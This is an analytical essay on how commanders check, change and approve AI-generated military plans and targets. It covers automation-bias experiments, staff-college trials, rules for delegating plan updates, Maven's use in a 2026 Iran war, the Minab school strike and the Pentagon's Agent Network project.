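Human staffs also produce faulty options, and about half of theirs failed according to the DASH figures. Errors in a machine's list alone are therefore no reason for a commander to prefer a human one. But a staff officer can often say which part of a plan seems doubtful, and a commander who has worked with the staff has a rough idea of what they tend to get wrong.

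Machine errors are also less likely to be independent, as the second sprint showed. If the software has no weather data, every option that relies on an infrared sensor may fail on the same cloudy night. If each option has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance that both the chosen option and the fallback are faulty is 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but can reach 10 per cent if they share a cause. Similarly, if eight of ten options from one tool cross at the farm track, this is weak evidence for crossing there, because they may all depend on the same mistaken figure for the town.

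The top-ranked option needs the most suspicion, because leaving out a constraint usually makes a plan look better. At the river, a plan that ignores the clash between tanks and bridge trucks on the farm track will appear faster than one that makes them take turns. If faulty options always ranked first, a tool whose options are viable 97 per cent of the time would put a faulty one at the top of 26 per cent of its lists of ten. This is the worst case, but it shows that the average for the whole list may not hold for the recommended option.

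Checking 300 options at five minutes each would take 25 hours, so it is more practical to check only the preferred option and one fallback, which takes ten minutes. The fallback is more useful if it depends on different equipment, routes and data. The checker also needs to know the subject, because a plan with a subtle error looks normal to everyone else. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favoured narrow uses of AI because operators then have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like.

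If 90 per cent of a tool's options are sound, and an expert catches four out of five faulty options and passes all the sound ones, an option that passes the check has about a 2 per cent chance of being faulty. But an expert who works only from the tool's own data will miss any fault caused by a gap in that data, so the check does not reduce the risk of those faults.

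## Do people change or reject what a machine proposes?

Checking a machine's options protects a commander only if people reject the faulty ones. No public study measures how often commanders change or reject courses of action made by software. The Air Force has published how many options its tools produced in 2025, but not how many the operators used, changed or rejected. The nearest figure comes from the retired officer who changed at most 2 to 3 per cent of the entries in CADET's plans, but no troops depended on that result.

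Most experiments test simpler decisions, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. Their results differ on whether people trust machines too much or too little, partly because the researchers set different tasks.

### Automation bias, aversion and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a set of case studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a brigade commander approves a route that can't carry tanks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a staff might never ask whether the river is rising because no warning appeared on the screen.

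The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice and follow their own judgement even when the evidence supports the machine.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer on everything a person considers afterwards. A commander who sees the town crossing first may judge the farm track only against the town crossing, and never think of a third site. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, an older study of civilian flight planning, tested three versions of a planning tool on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. Seeing the computer's suggestion while they were still working on the problem themselves affected how well people guarded against its errors. One version led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan.

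Anchoring matters more when officers review plans instead of building them. Officers who build a plan choose the route, the timings and the order of march, and they remember the options they rejected, which reviewers do not see. At the river, the officer who set bridge-building to start at 22:00 knows that the time depends on the fake crossing at the town, but a reviewer sees only the time and has no reason to question it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a fundamentally different mental task from building one. It adds that better models may make the problem worse, because persuasive reasoning can conceal a weak assumption.

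### What civilians did

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave a first answer in each round. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

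Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. They also switched more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice.

Background in AI had a curved effect. The table gives the estimated chance that a person switched after advice from an AI:

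| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who know a little about AI seem the easiest to sway, and that could include many officers in their first months with a new planning tool. Switching isn't always a mistake, since the advice was right in half of the conditions. But with only two answers to choose from, that made it no more accurate than a coin toss, whatever participants had heard about its testing.

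### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group.

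Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that people are more likely to discount good advice than to follow bad advice. These figures are doubtful. The researchers say they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and to count keeping a correct answer as rejecting the advice.

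Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. The adviser's testing hardly affected how often the matched civilians switched. West Point's training may explain this, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the cadets were volunteers and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

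*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found distrust of machines among Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real system that supports targeting decisions. The abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports 2,015 participants across two experiments. According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

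The result shows how much people trusted software relative to intelligence officers, not how well they catch errors. Someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many of its mistakes. People are also more likely to reconsider a strike that may kill civilians than a start time or a fuel table.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch 12 video clips each and decide whether to shoot a person who appeared near friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a detectable effect on the cadets' decisions, perhaps because the cadets trusted their own eyes. A sample of 81 could be too small to detect a modest effect. The finding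 is also unlikely to apply to planning, because a commander choosing between two crossings can't see whether the farm track will hold or where the enemy's tanks will go.

The evidence on senior officers is about what they say they would trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They reported more trust in AI that had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. Planning software looks non-lethal, so officers may trust it more readily than a weapon, even though a bad plan can kill more people.

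These experiments may understate how much people defer to a good planning tool. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 97 per cent of a tool's options are viable, an officer has to check 33 of them, on average, to find one that isn't, and after a week of doing so many officers will check less carefully.

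Organisations can also train people to defer to machines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two similar air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. In 2003 Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these incidents, a person gave the confirmation the system needed before it could fire.

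The Navy trained its crews to doubt their equipment and make more decisions themselves. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as civilian. Planners usually have hours to decide, rather than the minutes at most that these crews had, but the Patriot cases suggest that an approval step offers little protection if training rewards quick approval.

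### Staffs that planned with AI

Exercises at two American staff colleges come closer to planning, though nobody published a count of accepted and refused outputs.

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which a language model judged the result of each turn. For the first course of action, the staff gave the model detailed prompts, and its results favoured their own side so consistently that people often had to intervene. Shorter prompts for the second course of action gave more realistic results.

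In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that friendly strength would afterwards be 75 per cent and enemy strength 40 per cent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The estimate was based on fully available air support and artillery, while the staff had assumed, without realising it, that both would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak air support and artillery, the estimate of friendly strength fell to 55 per cent.

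The staff had doubted the machine and found a hidden assumption of their own. They could do so because they already had a rough idea of how such a fight should end. The rerun shows that the model responded sensibly to its inputs. Weist and colleagues say it also proved the model's logic sound, but a second answer from the same model can't show that a real battalion would keep 75 per cent of its strength.

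At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students could use a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report from surveys and usage data that students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps. They often asked one another instead. They were also more likely to use it outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when playing a supply or information planner than when planning artillery.

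That is reasonable, since people gain most from help with subjects they don't know. But it also means they rely on the software most where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

### Three hundred options per problem

Major General Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense, expects that for the foreseeable future a person will have to make sure machine-made options are "all viable". Henley reports that in the second Air Force sprint, a single vendor's tool produced about 300 options for each of 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds an option, which is barely enough time to read it and too little to check its fuel, one person would need two and a half hours per problem and 50 hours for all 20. A headquarters would need 50 reviewers to keep up with that one tool.

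So software has to filter the list, and the filter becomes part of the decision. If the commander sees three options out of 300, the filter has already removed 99 per cent of them. A record of the commander turning down two of the three would leave out almost all the rejected options.

The filter's rule can matter more than the quality of the options. Suppose 270 of the 300 options cross the river at the town, 27 use the farm track and three use a ford upstream. A filter that shows the three highest scores may show three versions of the town crossing. One that shows the best option for each site lets the commander choose among all three crossings. But grouping by site can hide other differences, such as whether the plan includes a deception. Schubert and colleagues, whose program groups similar layouts, list the best way to group results as an open question.

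A headquarters can check a filter quickly by sampling the options it discards. If one in ten discarded options deserved a place on the commander's list, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 65 per cent of the time. Reading ten options at 30 seconds each takes five minutes. An officer who finds a good option in the sample should add it to the commander's list and question the rule that discarded it.

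### What a smaller staff could lose

If software does most of the drafting and filtering, a headquarters may need fewer officers. Weist and Kepley's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compared 14 staff-college students with two students who built and ran a set of AI agents. The larger group spent about five hours on mission analysis (roughly 70 person-hours), while the pair spent two (4 person-hours), including one hour setting up the agents.

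The pair's briefing matched 60 per cent of the larger group's, or 90 per cent when slides that depended on maps and graphics were excluded. It lacked risk assessments, an omission Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions. Their score measures how closely the briefing resembled the human product, so it doesn't show which team made fewer mistakes or would have noticed a mistake in the other's work.

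War on the Rocks favours smaller staffs, partly because they can disperse more easily and give off fewer electronic signals for the enemy to find. It would cut the people who produce information and keep those with the experience to challenge it. It also warns that such a staff may get out of practice at planning without machines and be unable to plan when the network fails or the data become unreliable. The staff-college figures suggest that two people would need 35 hours to do the 70 person-hours of analysis by hand, leaving the river brigade only one of the 36 hours it has to take the high ground.

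The loss of skill could take years to appear. Officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by making bad plans and having them criticised. If junior officers no longer build plans, a headquarters may eventually run out of experienced people to review them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe an Air France crash in which the autopilot shut off after inconsistent speed readings and the crew stalled the aircraft, after which critics worried that automation had eroded pilots' skills. No public study has measured officers' planning skill before and after they adopted AI tools, so a similar loss in headquarters is a plausible risk but not an established effect.

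Defenders of the tools can reply that human staffs also filter, anchor and make mistakes. In the Air Force's third sprint, fewer than half of the options that people produced were viable.

A large staff may not provide many independent checks. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a given fault and they all look separately, at least one of 14 will notice it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for two officers. Extra people help less if each assumes that somebody else has checked. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, describe a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

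More options can also give the commander a wider choice, particularly if the alternative is a single plan finished at the last minute. Weist and Kepley argue that AI frees officers from routine drafting to think about the problem, though that depends on how the headquarters uses the time it saves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues, by contrast, that systems that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over judgements they should make themselves.

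The defenders are right that a human staff is a poor standard for judging safety. Their reply to the concern about dependence is weaker, because when the network fails, a fallible staff that can still plan by hand is better than one that cannot.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is for people to form a view before they see the machine's answer, though the direct evidence is civilian. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty and received incorrect AI advice. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgement. The flight-planning study also found that early suggestions were harmful. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the West Point cadets always gave their own answer first, so a staff that starts from the software's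 list may defer to it more than they did.

A brigade commander could spend ten minutes writing down a preferred crossing, the reason for it and what would change the decision. The commander might then anchor on that first idea and dismiss a better one from the software.

Evidence for showing the assumptions behind an option is mixed. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in software and trust in intelligence officers, but it could have done so by making people more likely to approve any recommendation, good or bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. The designs that work best make people verify the output for themselves. A statement such as "Assumes all artillery is available" is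 therefore more useful than a page of reasoning, because an officer can check it with the artillery.

Dissimilar options should weaken anchoring for a similar reason, since they give the commander something to compare with the favourite. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with military planners.

The evidence for simple instruction is better. In the flight-simulation study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than those who weren't. In another study, making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. A headquarters could easily adopt these measures, though a tired staff may respond differently from aircrews in a simulator.

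The evidence for red teams is weaker than their popularity suggests. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove recommend using AI as a red team because they say it has no bias towards friendly forces, but their own model favoured the friendly side when given detailed prompts. A red team that uses the same model and data as the planners will probably miss the same problems. A human red team should help more if it has its own sources and is specifically asked to find ways the plan could fail, since adding a colleague alone didn't help the aircrews.

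Seeded errors are deliberate faults that trainers hide among sound options. In the Lyell and Coiera review, people checked better when an aid was less consistently right, which gives some reason to expect seeded errors to work. In Aviation Today (2000), the researcher Linda Skitka suggested pointing out potential errors during training as the most immediate step, but conceded that there were no quick answers. Trainers should seed errors only in exercises, because a missed error in a real operation could reach the battalions.

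Such exercises could also supply the missing figures on how often officers reject machine-made options. Trainers would mix faulty and sound plans, tell some officers that the plans came from software and others that they came from a staff, and count how often each group rejected sound plans and approved faulty ones. They would need about 200 decisions on faulty plans in each group to distinguish a 10 per cent rate of wrong approvals from a 20 per cent rate. If every officer judged ten faulty plans, each group would need 20 officers, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

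The case for regular practice without the system rests mostly on reasoning. Aviation Today argues that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to practise their skills are probably better at monitoring it when it is on. A headquarters can do the same by planning an operation by hand, with the network off and the staff it would have in war. If mission analysis then takes two officers 35 hours, the headquarters has cut too many people.

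## What happens to the commander's decision when plans are updated during a war?

A commander approves one version of a plan, but the plan may change dozens of times a day once units are moving. Most of these changes are too small to need the commander's attention. A headquarters therefore needs to decide in advance which changes its staff or software may make and which must go back to the commander for a new decision.

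Units learn of a change through an amending order, which the US Army calls a fragmentary order. This order gives only the new parts and leaves the rest of the original order in force. Because it carries the commander's authority, anyone who can release one can change the commander's plan. Under the Army's 2014 manual, commanders may delegate the approval of orders. A headquarters could write this delegation into its planning software as a set of limits.

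### Three changes in one night

Suppose the brigade commander at the river has approved the crossing at the farm track. The crossing is the main effort, the task that gets priority for artillery, engineers and supplies. Three proposed changes reach the headquarters that evening.

A fallen tree has blocked the fuel trucks' road, and the software finds another route that gets them there eight minutes late. The enemy's tanks have started moving south, so a planner wants to use the branch that moves the bridge back to the town, which would make the town the main effort. Enemy observers have moved to the edge of a village where families from the town are sheltering, and an artillery officer wants to shift a planned barrage 600 metres towards the village.

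| Proposed change | Entries altered in the plan | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| New route for the fuel trucks | 14 | Software or a staff officer, within set limits |
| New main effort at the town | 220 | The brigade commander, at the decision point |
| Barrage moved towards the village | 1 | The brigade commander with legal advice, or the division |

A good rule is to send back to the commander any change that affects something they weighed when approving the plan, such as the main effort, the accepted risks or the danger to civilians. A rule that sent back only large changes would miss the barrage, which alters a single coordinate. Software can apply the first rule only if the staff have entered what the commander weighed. If nobody has recorded the families in the village, the software will treat the barrage as a trivial change.

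The commander has approved the branch only as an option. Software can monitor reports of the tanks and draft the amending order before the bridge trucks reach the decision point, which gives the commander more time to think. The commander could also delegate the choice, for instance by telling the deputy to switch to the town if the tanks pass a certain crossroads while the commander is out of contact. A program could apply the same rule, but the deputy might notice that only three tanks had passed the crossroads and the rest had turned back.

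The brigade commander may not have the authority to approve the barrage. If the rules of engagement reserve approval of fire near occupied buildings for the division, the request has to go there. A change made at ten at night also skips the legal advice given during a wargame, unless the headquarters specifically asks for it.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose the software may delay the crossing by up to 15 minutes without the commander's approval. Five separate delays of 12 minutes would each be within the limit, but together they would make the brigade cross an hour late. The software should therefore measure each change against the last version the commander approved, not the last update.

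An approval can become outdated even if the plan does not change. If the barrage had been aimed at the village from the start, and the families had arrived after the commander approved it, the commander would have approved it believing the village was empty. The record of an approval should therefore list the facts it depends on and their dates, and the decision should go back to the commander when one of those facts is no longer true or is too old to rely on.

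### If the commander doesn't answer

Whether a commander is in the loop or on the loop matters most when they are asleep or out of radio contact. If the commander must approve changes to the plan (in the loop), the old plan stays in force until they respond. If changes go ahead unless the commander vetoes them (on the loop), the new plan takes effect without a response.

When a commander doesn't respond to an updated plan, neither keeping the old plan nor adopting the new one is always safer. If a flood carries away a bridge, for example, tanks following the old plan will reach a river they can't cross. It makes more sense to choose the default for each kind of change. Silence can count as consent to a new fuel route, but when the plan for a barrage changes, silence should mean that nobody fires, because both the old and new versions may now be wrong.

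A commander can't supervise every change to a plan. If the software proposes 30 changes an hour and each takes two minutes to read, reading them fills the hour. A commander who is formally on the loop for all 30 will in practice watch very few, so sending only the important ones gives the commander more control than sending them all.

### Scale AI's self-repairing plans

Scale AI, the main Thunderforge contractor, wants to move commanders further away from individual changes to plans. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), describes AI agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. These would produce living plans that "self-heal as the battlefield changes". Commanders would move from in the loop to on the loop, setting the strategic intent and directing the machine's logic. The post is a vendor's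 case for something it is building and includes no test results.

The argument rests on speed. Tadross and Jonker say that a war with China might not allow even two days for planning, and that commanders who manually review "every data packet" create a fatal bottleneck. They are right that this review should stop, but Army and NATO doctrine never made it the commander's job. The river commander has perhaps two decisions to make that night, about the crossing site and the barrage. Nothing is lost if someone else settles the fuel route, but leaving the commander out of the choice of crossing site gives up the important decision to save half an hour.

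Setting the intent doesn't replace choosing a course of action. Crossing at the town could satisfy the brigade commander's intent, and so could crossing at the farm track, with or without shelling near the village. A planning system could repair the plan several times, stay within the intent each time, and still end up with a course of action the commander had rejected.

The overnight simulations have a similar limit because they test the plan as it stood that night. A repair at noon produces a new version that is untested unless the software runs the simulations again. Tadross and Jonker say that the company's testing is meant to keep agents within the rules of engagement and policy limits. They don't say which repairs would need the commander's approval, so it is hard to judge how much control a commander "on the loop" would have.

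### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

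Accounts differ on how far the software chose targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude didn't directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source who knew Claude's military uses told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. These accounts may describe the same work, because a point of interest becomes a suggested target once an officer puts it on a list.

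Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. None of the accounts gives the number of suggestions people rejected. The software reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets, and US forces reportedly struck about 1,000. These figures don't show that officers accepted every suggestion, because both are round numbers from different reports that may not be counting the same things.

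### One target every 86 seconds

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) and most other reports give a figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This is the average gap between strikes. It doesn't show how long anyone spent considering each target, because work on different targets can overlap.

Many people work on different targets at once. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington research institute, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, with a turnaround "potentially under four hours". He was not speaking for the military and did not say when the four hours begin. If each target takes four hours from start to finish, about 167 are in progress at any moment. Each could receive between a few minutes and several hours of work, depending on how many people are working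 on them.

The opening strikes also drew on Iranian targets that officials had been developing for several years. Officials reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports both details second-hand. Officials told Bloomberg that the breakdown of negotiations then left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. If one commander had approved all of them in four 12-hour days, he or she would have had just under three minutes for each target. Ten commanders sharing the list would have had almost half an hour for each. The number of approvers isn't public.

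Three minutes may be enough for a commander to approve a target if others have checked it properly. It therefore matters who last checked the facts, how recently, and whether the commander could tell. Earlier planning counts as attention to the target only if the target has not changed since someone studied it.

The first day was also unusually fast. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month, an average of roughly 450 a day, or about one every three minutes. That is still very fast, but less than half the first day's rate.

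### Targets and courses of action

Choosing a course of action for a war means deciding what the force should achieve, by what means and in what order. This includes deciding whether to begin with an overwhelming air assault and whether to attack the enemy's leaders. Target selection comes later and involves deciding which buildings, vehicles or people to strike to carry out that choice.

The evidence from Iran is almost entirely about target selection. Reports describe Maven assembling intelligence, recommending and prioritising targets, and speeding up checks that each target fitted the operation's objectives. They don't describe it drawing up several courses of action for a commander to choose from. Former officials told CBS News that AI can help the military wargame scenarios, but they were speaking about such tools in general. There is therefore little evidence from the war about whether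 commanders change or reject courses of action that software generates.

A course of action can determine how much time is left for the work that follows from it. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. A smaller opening attack, or the same attack spread over a week, would have left more time for each check. People chose the overwhelming assault, and a faster targeting tool probably made it look more feasible than it would have before.

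Updating a target list quickly can also hide that nobody has reconsidered the plan. O'Connor cites a report that by July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring success. Feldstein is judging from outside, but the exhausted list is consistent with his view. A headquarters could guard against this by setting a decision point independent of the list, such as a review after 14 days of whether the strikes are changing the enemy's behaviour.

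### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 killed.

The site had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base together, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance (Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). The main US targeting record still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a separate tool that was not connected to the database planners used for the strike list.

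Databases carried warnings that some records were out of date. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, July) reported CNN's finding that senior commanders had bypassed such warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed places until last. That order is understandable because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change completely while its coordinates stay the same.

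This is the same problem as the outdated approval in the river example, but on a terrible scale. The warning didn't stop the strike or force anyone to reconsider that site. A system could instead hold every flagged record until a named person had checked it or accepted the risk of leaving it unchecked. The number of flagged records isn't public. If there had been 200, and each had taken an analyst half an hour to check, 20 analysts could have finished in five hours. With 800, they would have needed 20 hours, and a commander could have struck the verified targets first and left the rest for a later day.

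Several human reviews also missed the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders among the reviewers. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout these reviews. Adding reviewers does little to prevent such mistakes when they all start from the same wrong record.

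Two things could explain the high confidence despite the ignored warnings. Reviewers may have treated "out of date" as a routine label on old records rather than a reason to doubt what the site was. Or the officers who set the warnings aside may not have been the ones who later reviewed the target. Only the full inquiry could settle which is right.

Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Staffing cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, nobody from the team reviewed the school before the attack.

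### Did AI have a role?

Early reports mostly attributed the error to people rather than AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had been involved, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

By September the accounts had changed. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Bloomberg's findings, reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data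 or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

The record was wrong before Maven used it, so the software did not create the original error. No report shows that software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Maven may still have made people less likely to catch the error. The officials' account supports this, but they spoke anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. Even if they are right, staff working by hand might also have missed the analyst's note, which was in a separate tool.

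Palantir's later changes suggest that a better check was possible. According to Zee News, the company added a check to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags signs that should disqualify it, and this has already found some anomalies. The staff reportedly thought they already had a check of this kind. A headquarters should therefore list in writing what its software does not check, because people tend to assume that a capable system covers the obvious things.

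The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying it. Bloomberg's sources instead emphasised the outdated label on the building. Both problems could have contributed, but new intelligence about a person's whereabouts requires a different check from an old record of a building's use.

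The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. Cohen reports that the investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) complained in a letter that the department had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released its findings, and O'Connor found the same in late November.

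The delay matters for planning as well as for accountability. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted the interview material to a few officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. If one building's record was wrong because nobody had rechecked a fixed site, other records probably have the same fault. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

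### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, while the Minab inquiry was still unpublished, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to speed up the commander's part of the work. It is the second of seven priority projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy, and the department's AI office leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds.

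Agent Network comes closer to the choice among plans than Maven's reported work in Iran did. MeriTalk reports that the agents will recommend courses of action and will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting. The headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, refers instead to target options. A list of things to strike next is much narrower than a course of action, which also covers what the force is trying to achieve and why.

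Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The announcement also says people will have supervisory roles and promises testing and oversight. These statements don't cover a change of main effort, a switch to a branch plan or a new route, none of which is a targeting decision. "Supervisory" could describe a commander who approves each change or one who can only stop it.

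Generating options in seconds saves little time when the decision itself needs half an hour of thought. If options arrive continuously, a commander who has just approved one may receive a slightly better one before the amending order has gone out. The limits on re-planning that spare battalions from constant revision would also help the commander, provided they let an option through when an accepted risk has grown or a decision point is near.

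Another Army command is already working out which tasks AI agents may do alone. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank says his staff ask whether an agent can do each task alone or whether it is "still something a human should check". For now, people check all of the agents' work, and he intends to give the agents more freedom gradually as they prove reliable.

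This approach would suit the fuel trucks at the river. If software handled 300 route changes without a serious mistake, the commander could be fairly confident that such mistakes occur less than about 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. The approach would work badly for the main effort. A commander may move that only a few times in a campaign, each time in different circumstances, so the software can't build up a comparable record.

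## Who is answerable for a plan that a machine helped to make?

When software drafts a plan and people approve it, half a dozen of them may miss a fatal mistake before anyone acts on the plan. Courts and armies cannot try or discipline a program, so the law applies to the people who planned and decided, and to the state they serve.

### Precaution and command responsibility

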